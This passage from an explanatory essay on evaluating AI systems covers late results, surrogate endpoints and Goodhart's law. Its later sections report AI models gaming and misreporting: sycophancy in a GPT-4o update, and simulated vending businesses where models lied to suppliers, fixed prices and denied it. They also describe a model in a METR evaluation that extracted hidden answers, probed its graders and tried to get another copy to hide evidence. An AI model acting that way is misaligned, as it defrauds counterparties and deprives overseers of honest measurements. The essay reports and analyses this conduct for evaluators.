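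Forecasts stay useful after the models that made them are replaced. Once the one-year questions are resolved, evaluators can check whether the models that led at 30 days also led at a year. If they usually did, a new model's 30-day score is stronger evidence of its long-range skill. Making the same check on ten-year forecasts takes ten years, but evaluators can then use the result when judging every later model.

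### Scoring new models on old cases

Some results can be reused to score later models. A hospital that has followed 100,000 women for two years after a mammogram can give the same images to a new AI reader and score it in days. Weather researchers do the same when they test a new model on past weather. The main requirements are that the new model hasn't learned the results during training and that its answers couldn't have changed them. Treatment advice can change what happens to a patient, so re-scoring suits diagnosis and prediction better than treatment.

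Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymised notes, the tool's responses and patients' results from the Kenyan trial within a year of publication. A newer model could read notes from the 4,654 patients whose officers worked without the tool, and researchers could count how often it raised a red alert for the 94 whose treatment later failed. They should also count its alerts for the other patients, because a model that flags everyone would catch all 94. Notes from officers who used the tool are less suitable because GPT-4o's alerts had already influenced what they wrote.

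This test would show whether the new model recognises patients at risk, but not whether officers would have followed its advice or whether those patients would then have recovered. The data will become less useful once they are public, because later models may learn from them. A hospital or research group could instead keep the results private and run new models on the notes itself.

### Holding back the release

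A developer could also wait for the results before releasing a model. Drug companies do this because the law requires it of them and their competitors. An AI developer that waits alone may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't, so waiting makes sense only if others wait too or if the delay does less harm than it prevents. It is also practical only when results arrive fairly quickly. If developers had to wait two years for interval cancers, every model would be at least two years old when it was released.

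A staged release shortens the wait by giving the new version to a random fraction of users first. Suppose a clinic network with Penda's 400,000 visits a year gives the new version to a tenth of its patients, and 2% of treatments fail with the old version. By the sample-size formula used earlier, and ignoring clustering, about a week of visits would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures to 4%. Results take another 14 days to arrive, so the network could have its answer in about three weeks. Detecting a rise to 2.2% would take about 14 months of visits.

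A network could therefore catch a serious deterioration while the model is still at the top of the index, but it might not notice a small one until long after a newer model has taken over. Staged release also assumes that the first tenth of patients can recover from whatever goes wrong.

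## Using early signals in place of late results

An evaluator who can't wait years for a result may score the system on a surrogate, an early signal used in its place. Medicine has done this for decades, for example by measuring whether a tumour shrinks instead of how long the patient lives. According to Kaul and Khurshid, medical research relied far too heavily on surrogates by the 1990s, and medical AI now has a similar problem.

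### What a surrogate has to capture

Suppose a clinic tests an AI system that advises doctors on high blood pressure. The clinic wants to prevent strokes over the next five years, but after three months it knows only whether each patient's pressure is controlled and whether they still take their tablets. In past records, patients with controlled pressure had fewer strokes. That correlation isn't enough to make controlled pressure a good surrogate for stroke prevention, because the system might recommend a drug that lowers pressure but also causes bleeding in the brain.

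Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a stricter standard. Once we know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment they had should add nothing to our prediction of the late result. For an event that can happen at any time, such as a stroke, he wrote this as

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

where x is the treatment, S(t) is the record of the surrogate up to time t, and λ is the rate at which the event happens at time t to people who haven't had it yet. The surrogate must also carry some information about the event, so λ(t; S(t)) can't simply equal λ(t). In the clinic, two patients with the same pressure and the same tablet-taking would have to face the same risk of stroke whether or not the AI system advised their doctor. The system's whole effect on strokes would then pass through the two early signals.

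Prentice's own example shows how hard this is. Researchers wanted to judge breast screening programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the remaining cancers hardly ever kill, but narrow enough that a woman with an advanced cancer has the same risk of dying whether or not she was screened. Widening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

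Prentice also warned that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may predict heart disease well enough to compare two blood pressure drugs, but probably not two cholesterol drugs. A single drug can also affect a disease by several routes. Hormone therapy after menopause lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that the therapy increased heart problems. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, therefore required the treatment's effect on the surrogate to reliably predict its effect on the patient.

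### The surrogate index

One early signal seldom captures everything, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. The evaluator needs a set of past cases with both early signals and late results, and a new trial with only the early signals. The past cases supply a prediction of the late result for every combination of signals:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

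Y is the late result, S the early signals, and X whatever the evaluator knew about each person beforehand, such as age. The evaluator then calculates μ for everybody in the new trial and compares the two arms. In a randomised trial, the estimated effect is

τ = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

where W is 1 for people in the arm with the system and 0 for the others.

Here is the calculation for the invented clinic, with 1,000 patients in each arm and without X.

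| After three months | Strokes within five years in past records | Patients with the system | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controlled, taking tablets | 4% | 500 | 350 |
| Pressure controlled, not taking tablets | 6% | 100 | 100 |
| Pressure high, taking tablets | 8% | 250 | 300 |
| Pressure high, not taking tablets | 12% | 150 | 250 |
| Predicted strokes | | 64 | 74 |

The index predicts 10 fewer strokes per 1,000 patients, almost five years before anyone could count them.

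Besides random assignment, the method rests on two assumptions. *Surrogacy*, which is Prentice's criterion, means that the system's advice affects the late result only through the early signals. If the advice also caused 15 strokes per 1,000 by a route that affects neither early signal, the net effect would be 5 more strokes per 1,000, but the index would still show 10 fewer. *Comparability* means that the same early signals lead to the same late results in the past cases and in the new trial. If stroke prevention has improved since the past cases were recorded, so that every percentage in the table should be half as large, the system prevents 5 strokes per 1,000 rather than the 10 the index shows.

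Athey and colleagues prove that the data the method uses can't test these assumptions, because the past cases don't record who had the new system and the trial doesn't record the late results. But an evaluator can still limit the error that a failure of surrogacy would cause. If doctors are confident that the system's other effects on strokes can't exceed 5 per 1,000 in either direction, the true benefit is between 5 and 15 per 1,000, apart from chance.

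### Tests against results that later arrived

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work in the late 1980s. Researchers had randomly assigned people to the programme and followed them for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, fitted the index on 13,725 people from three other sites, and tried to predict the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The actual effect was a rise of 6.4 percentage points.

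| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index was nearly right, while the effect measured up to then was almost twice the true long-term effect because the programme's early gains faded. The index's accuracy is encouraging, especially because Riverside pushed people to take any job while the other sites put more weight on training. But nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough. An evaluator who applied the index after one quarter would have concluded that the programme hardly worked.

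*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success in business. Once the researchers had more than a month of data, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months.

Online companies have the most experience with this, since many run more than 10,000 experiments a year and few can wait for long-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts at a workshop, who agreed that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision on whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. The experts also thought that elaborate indices seldom beat the simplest surrogate, which is the same measure taken early.

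That advice seems to conflict with the employment data, where the early measure was far off on the size of the effect. But its direction was right, which is often all a company needs to know when deciding whether to launch a change. A government deciding whether a programme is worth its cost also needs to know the size.

The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues describe mostly involve quality. Facebook stopped using some quality measures, including one against clickbait, when ranking posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. An evaluator with only a month of data would have recommended the change.

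### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from cardiology. Heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress the extra beats. Researchers therefore expected the drugs to save lives, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs while doctors monitored their heartbeat. By March 1989 the researchers had recruited 2,309 patients, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. The researchers randomly assigned only those patients to continue the drug or take a placebo, so every patient in the comparison had already done well on the early signal.

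The *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of ten months of follow-up. Of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) summarises the final count, in which 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated.

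A surrogate index built from earlier heart attack patients would probably have predicted fewer deaths with the drugs, because patients with fewer extra heartbeats lived longer. The drugs must have killed people in some other way, and the researchers didn't know how. Adding more early signals might not have helped. Fainting, heart failure and new non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so doctors would have had no warning from the milder problems they normally watch for.

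Measuring deaths was feasible all along, because the harm was so large that about 1,500 patients and ten months were enough to show it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied this result to many kinds of heart patient whom the trial never studied. Evidence for or against a surrogate applies only to the patients and treatments tested.

### Practice scores and exam scores

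AI tutoring has a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions, developed with teachers' input, to give hints instead of answers. The rest used textbooks and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

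| Group | Practice score, compared with students without AI | Exam score, compared with students without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Students who do well in practice normally also do well in exams, so a school could reasonably treat practice scores as a surrogate for exam scores. In the trial, that relation failed in both AI groups. Students with GPT Base did better in practice but worse in exams, because they used it to get through the problems without learning how to solve them. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but barely changed exam scores. A school that judged the tutors by practice scores alone would have picked GPT Tutor, which did no harm, but would have wrongly expected it to raise exam scores a lot.

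The exam is also an early signal if the aim is for students to know mathematics years later. The sessions covered only about 15% of the semester's curriculum, so the trial can't show what a full year with either tutor would do.

A later experiment by Shen and Tamkin, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), found something similar among software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who wrote the code by hand, and they finished only slightly sooner. This isn't a replication, since it involved adults, a different skill and only 52 people. But it does make the Turkish result less likely to be peculiar to one school or to GPT-4.

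In six of the 28 cases collected by Mondal and Bhardwaj, evaluators mistook short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting ability. Testing people again without the system is a fairly easy way to avoid this error.

### Drugs designed with AI

Companies that use AI to design drugs often point to their success in early trials. A phase 1 trial mainly tests whether a drug is safe and what dose people tolerate. Phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and phase 3 tests this in many more patients. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded. The usual industry rate is about half. Of the ten that had finished phase 2, four succeeded, compared with an industry rate of around 30%.

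If these rates are accurate, about 35% of AI-discovered drugs would pass both phases, against 15% for others. But the phase 2 rate comes from only ten drugs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Phase 1 success is also weak evidence that a drug works. AI design may be better at avoiding toxic molecules without being better at choosing which biological process to target. If so, phase 1 success rates overstate how much AI improves the chance of producing a useful drug.

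Later results have been mixed. Recursion used AI to identify REC-994 as a possible treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. After a year, scans suggested that the highest dose might be shrinking patients' lesions. Longer follow-up didn't confirm this, and Recursion stopped developing the drug in May 2025. Rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs, did better in a phase 2 trial of 71 patients. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on placebo lost an average of 20. However, lung capacity is a surrogate for survival, and each group had fewer than 20 patients.

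The strongest result by the end of 2025 was for zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that its maker, Takeda, says succeeded in two phase 3 trials. The trials measured how much patients' skin cleared, which is much closer to what patients want than a scan or blood test result. People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug, because the software it came from relies heavily on simulating the physics of molecules.

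### Why superhuman systems strain the method

A surrogate index is built from past cases, which in most fields people handled with human methods. If the clinic's AI system imitated good doctors, its patients would reach controlled blood pressure in the usual ways, and the old stroke rates would probably apply. But a superhuman system is valuable largely because it does things that doctors don't, so those rates may not apply to its patients.

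The evaluator can sometimes see the problem in the data, because the method requires every combination of early signals in the new trial to occur in the past cases too. If the system lowers patients' blood pressure further than doctors ever have, the past cases provide no stroke rate for such patients, so any prediction is an extrapolation.

The problem is harder to notice when the signals look normal and only the route to them is new. All 500 patients in the top row of the clinic's table might have got there through a combination of drugs that no doctor has ever prescribed. Their three-month readings would match those of past patients, so the index would still give each of them a 4% risk of stroke. The developers may also have trained the system on the early signal, which would reward it for finding such routes.

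The index can miss benefits as well. Suppose the system notices that a common painkiller raises the risk of stroke and advises patients to stop taking it. If blood pressure and tablet-taking don't change, the index shows no effect, even though there will be fewer strokes. An evaluator who relies on the index might then prefer a weaker system that improves blood pressure in the usual way.

This also makes the Netflix figure of 95% less reassuring. It came from changes to an existing product, and Sigerson and colleagues list new products and radical changes among the cases where simple surrogates can perform poorly.

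The evaluator can split the cases, as when scoring a system from past treatment records. A pharmacist could check which recommended treatments appear in the past records, without judging whether the system is right. The evaluator should then use the index only for patients who had those treatments, and wait for the other patients' results. Five-year results from an earlier AI system would also help, but only to the extent that the new system works the same way.

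### Checking a surrogate and retiring it

The evaluator should begin before the trial and continue until the late results arrive:

1. List every way the system could affect the late result, including harms, and choose an early signal for each where one exists. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising. Clicks alone would favour misleading adverts, while clicks together with time spent on the website are harder to mistake for real interest.
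2. Fit the prediction on past experiments if there are enough of them. Ordinary records are more likely to mislead because of confounding. Sigerson and colleagues note, for example, that users with more free time are more active on a website this week and also more likely to be there next year.
3. Test the prediction on a past trial or site whose late results the evaluator has set aside, as Athey and colleagues did with Riverside. Fix the signals and the waiting time before looking at the answer.
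4. In the new trial, count the cases whose early signals or treatments have no match in the past data, and report them separately.
5. Calculate how large an effect outside the surrogate would reverse the decision. For the invented clinic it is 10 extra strokes per 1,000. The heart drugs caused almost five times as many extra deaths.
6. Keep following people in both arms until the late results arrive. By the formula for sample size, confirming a fall from 74 to 64 strokes per 1,000 would take about 10,000 patients in each arm, which the clinic doesn't have. But about 370 in each would be enough to detect a harm as large as the one in the heart trial.
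7. When the late results arrive, compare people who had the same early signals in the two arms. If those with the system did better or worse, part of its effect bypassed the surrogate.

Following both arms means withholding the system from some people after the early signal suggests it helps. Sigerson and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of long experiments, but they conclude that nobody can validate a surrogate index without running at least a few. Companies also tend to stop experiments that look bad early on, so they have less evidence about how well a surrogate predicts harm than how well it predicts benefit. Evaluators should therefore also follow some of the versions that look bad early on, where that is safe.

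The plan should state in advance when evaluators will stop using the surrogate. If the late result is death, one trial in which it clearly goes the opposite way from the surrogate's prediction should be enough. For milder results, the evaluator might allow the predicted and measured effects to differ by up to a fixed amount, such as half the predicted benefit. A surrogate should also lose its approval when a new version of the system starts to use treatments that the past data don't contain, even if nobody has found any harm. Approval should expire after a set period, because Sigerson and colleagues report that old relations between surrogates and late results go out of date.

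Once a surrogate has failed, evaluators should review the earlier decisions that relied on it and check those systems against late results where they exist. If they add a signal that would have predicted the failure, the new index needs a fresh trial before anyone relies on it, because they chose the signal to fit that failure.

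## How outcome measures are gamed

A surrogate can mislead an evaluator without anybody trying to exploit it, as the count of extra heartbeats did in the heart drug trial. Any outcome measure, early or late, is more likely to mislead once people choose or train systems to score well on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy, and Goodhart's law now covers several ways a measure can diverge from the goal.

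### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional mechanism operates whenever a measure is imperfect and somebody picks the highest score. Suppose a company has 100 versions of an AI system. Their true quality, G, follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The company can't see G. It sees only the measure

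M = G + ξ

where ξ is random error with the same spread as G. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winner's score is quality and half is luck. Its true quality is therefore about 1.8. If the company could see quality directly, it would get a version with a quality of 2.5.

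| Versions tried | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Average quality of the truly best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The winner's score overstates its quality even though nobody has cheated, and the overstatement grows with the number of versions tried. Choosing by the measure is still much better than choosing at random, which gives an average quality of 0.

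This mild result depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model with occasional enormous errors. If the errors have a thick enough tail compared with quality, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with lower quality. As a simplified example, suppose each of the 100 versions also has a 1% chance of exploiting a fault in the test that adds 10 points to its score. There is a 63% chance that at least one version does so, and that version will almost certainly win, however bad it is. The winner's average quality falls from 1.8 to about 0.8.

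In the extremal mechanism, a system pushes a measure outside the range where people observed its relation to the goal. For example, a system scored only on patients' blood pressure might lower it so far that they faint and their organs get too little blood.

The causal mechanism occurs when someone changes a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Good answers may be longer because they contain more information. If developers reward length, they will get longer answers that are no better.

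In the adversarial mechanism, someone whose aims differ from the measurer's responds to the measure. In a story about colonial India, which may be a legend, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its experiments as unlikely to capture this mechanism, because the models were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately. Some newer models do exploit faults in their tests.

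### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and started withdrawing the update the next day.

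Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use test questions instead of live users, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

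The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers when they read them, but not whether the answers were good for them afterwards. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and gets an enthusiastic yes can press thumbs-up long before finding out whether quitting was wise. That rating can be mistaken for a result because it comes from the user and not from an expert, but in Silver and Sutton's terms it is closer to a chef's prediction about a cake than to the verdict of someone who has eaten it.

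The A/B test was also less independent than it seemed. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards it used to train the update, then used ratings of the same kind to decide whether the update was an improvement. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to earn more of them, whether or not its advice gets better. OpenAI's early assessment was that adding the rating data and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

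OpenAI did see the problem in wider results, after about two days of monitoring the full release. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The testers' unease was justified this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell from this one case how much weight to give their unease.

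OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but people can stay satisfied for a long time with a system that always agrees with them.

### Businesses run by AI

Andon Labs, the company that worked with Anthropic on its office shop, also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2. An AI model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a year to make as much money as it can. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers by email and deals with customers who want refunds. Some suppliers are dishonest, and some deliveries arrive late or not at all. The headline score is the amount of money the model has at the end of the year, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains.

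The table shows the average balances for five recent models and the conduct reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the conduct occurred in "arena" games, in which several models run vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to remove |
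| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts for months. In another, it told a new supplier that a competitor was charging prices the competitor had refused to offer, and the new supplier matched them. That discount raised the final balance as much as it would have if Opus 5.5 had bargained honestly for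 it.

GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so an evaluator who saw only the balances couldn't tell which models had behaved well or assume that the richest had behaved worst. The balances are also imprecise. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* reports a margin of $2,094 either way on Opus 5's balance, which is more than Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.7 or Opus 5.5.

Older models have the same problem. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes how Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged just over $8,000, fixed prices with its rivals and steered them towards expensive suppliers, and months later in the simulation denied having done so. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also fabricated supplier bids, and warns that a simulation doesn't prove a model would act the same way in a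 live business. A real shop that refused refunds might lose customers, and one that fixed prices might end up in court, but some of those losses would come after the one-year period that the benchmark measures.

AI systems selling to real customers have mostly lost money. The shop at Anthropic's office did so at first, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Staff goaded the AI into steep discounts, and it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The shop's accounts show the discounts but not the false claim. Futurism reports that an AI given $1,000 to run a kiosk at the Wall Street Journal's office bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

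Over a short period, a profit measure can reward an AI system for doing almost nothing. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI models invent businesses and compete for real profit. The fifteen businesses it lists have made twelve sales in total, and each has lost between $18 and $503. They may just be new, but if the contest ended at those figures, the winner would be the business that lost $18, which has never sold anything. Santa Picked Up, which has made four sales, would rank well below it with a loss of $177.

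### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

An AI system can pass a software test without doing the work, even though a pass-or-fail result leaves less room for argument than the results of a business. METR uses software tasks to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR reported more detected cheating in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had run with the same software (METR, 2026).

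METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, a model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
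| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

The estimates differ because each makes a different assumption about whether the model would have solved those tasks without cheating, which nobody can observe. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it never would have, which is probably too harsh, since a model may cheat on a task it could have done. Counting them as successes assumes it always would have. Excluding them assumes it would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. Excluding them also left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the interval became extremely wide.

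METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. Instead, it used other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the difference between two models' cheating rates may come from the test.

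METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misconduct. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. A system could therefore game the cheating rate too, so a fall in the rate could mean either more honesty or better concealment.

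### Surgeons' published death rates

People game outcome measures too, and heart surgery is one of the best-studied examples. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after coronary bypass operations, adjusted for how sick the patients were, so that people could choose a good hospital or surgeon. By New York's own figures, the policy was a great success. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the state's adjusted death rate had fallen from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992.

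Adjusting death rates for how sick patients are protects surgeons who take hard cases only if the formula includes everything the surgeon can see. Suppose the formula gives each of 100 patients a 5% risk of death. The surgeon notices that 30 of them are frail and judges that their real risk is 12%, while the other 70 have a risk of 2%. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about five patients die, as the formula predicts. If the surgeon turns away the frail patients, the death rate falls to 2%, and the surgeon looks much better than average without becoming more skilful. But if a quarter of the frail patients die without the operation, about nine of the 100 patients die instead of five.

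Many surgeons said they had responded in this way. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors for a 1996 study by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

*Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues, examined what happened to patients after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass surgery. It used records from 1987 to 1994 of elderly Americans insured by Medicare, the public health programme, and compared the two states with the rest of the country. It also followed people who had heart attacks, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons can't influence who belongs to that group. After the rates were published, surgeons performed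 more bypass operations, but on healthier patients. Sicker patients had worse results, and hospital costs rose. Publishing the rates helped match sick patients to suitable hospitals, but the researchers concluded that it did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

A 1998 study by Eric Peterson and colleagues suggests otherwise. It found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally, and it found no sign that New Yorkers had to leave the state to find a surgeon. But the death rate among patients who have an operation can fall because surgeons improve or because they avoid sicker patients. The heart attack records are better evidence on this point because they include the patients surgeons turned away.

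An AI system that is allowed to refuse cases or pass them to a person can improve its figures by avoiding the cases most likely to go badly. An evaluator should therefore count the results of every case that arrived, including those the system refused or handed over.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

Economists have proved mathematically that some common tests of forecasts can be gamed, even when the forecaster can't change the outcome, as with the weather.

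A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain, on about 80% of the days for which they forecast 80%, and so on. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass a test of calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

One method uses only the forecaster's past record. The forecaster keeps a tally of how often it rained after each percentage they announced. If the tally for some percentage matches it exactly, they announce that one. Otherwise there are two neighbouring percentages, say 40% and 41%, where it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too seldom after the higher one. The forecaster picks between these two at random, with odds that depend on how far off each tally is. If it rains, the lower tally gets worse or the higher one gets better, depending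 on which they announced, and if it stays dry, the reverse happens. With the right odds, these effects nearly cancel on average, so the errors grow much more slowly than the number of days.

Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to a very wide class of tests. The conditions are that the test

1. looks only at one forecaster's forecasts and at what happened,
2. reaches a verdict after a limited number of events, and
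3. passes a true expert, meaning someone who knows the real probabilities, with a high chance such as 95%, whatever those probabilities are.

A forecaster who knows the rules of any such test and may choose forecasts at random can pass it with the same 95% chance, whatever the outcomes.

The proof treats the test as a game against an opponent who picks the weather and wants the forecaster to fail. If the opponent had to reveal their probabilities first, the forecaster could announce the same ones, which would make them a true expert, and they would pass 95% of the time. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that it doesn't matter who commits first in a game like this, as long as both players may choose at random. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that passes just as often without knowing the opponent's probabilities.

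The theorem proves that such a strategy exists, but not that any AI system uses one. For some tests, the strategy takes an impractical amount of computation. Even so, the theorem means that passing a calibration test is weak evidence of knowledge.

Comparing rival forecasters on the same events avoids the problem. Suppose the real chance of rain is 80% on half of all days and 20% on the other half. An expert forecasts the real chance each day, while an ignorant rival always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. The expert averages 0.16 and the rival 0.25, and lower is better. By the usual formula for statistical power, about 56 days would give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

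An ignorant forecaster who can game a fixed standard can't do the same when compared with an informed rival, because they would have to match forecasts that contain information they lack. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, and separately Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, proved versions of this in 2008. If one of two rivals knows the real probabilities, the right kind of comparison will show which one does, unless the other's forecasts are nearly the same.

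Competing forecasters have to submit their forecasts at the same time, or an ignorant one can copy the other. The comparison also produces a winner when neither knows anything. An evaluator can guard against this by including a simple baseline, such as always forecasting the season's average rate of rain, and ignoring any system that doesn't beat it. The comparison can then show that one forecaster is better than another, but not that either has reached the limit of what anyone could know.

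### Defences and their limits

A held-out measure is one that nobody used to train or choose the system, like the sealed year of market data on which Qian and colleagues tested trading strategies. If the company with 100 versions retested its winner on fresh data, the score would average 1.8, the winner's true quality, instead of 3.5. As with the sealed year, fresh data no longer prevents an inflated score if the company keeps submitting new versions until one does well.

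Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, discusses keeping a measure secret so that people can't game it. He also suggests choosing the measure after the work is finished. Both make the evaluation harder to trust, because people can't check beforehand whether it is fair, and an evaluator who chooses late has more opportunity to favour somebody. A capable system may also uncover the secret, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the expected answer from hidden code.

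Using several measures at once makes gaming harder because, as Manheim notes, each one usually rewards different behaviour. It also reduces the effect of luck. If the company averaged two measures with independent errors, the winner's true quality would rise from 1.8 to about 2.0. But adding a measure doesn't help if it has the same error as the others. For example, OpenAI tracked users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and all three could improve if a model told people what they wanted to hear.

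Combining several measures also requires weights, and a system trained on the weighted total can learn to game that total. Manheim suggests instead using some measures as a minimum standard and not rewarding improvement beyond it. An evaluator of AI-run businesses could reject any model that lied to suppliers and rank the rest by balance. Of the five models in the table, only GPT-6 Astra would remain. This rule works only if someone finds the lies, which Andon Labs did by reading the models' emails, notes and reasoning.

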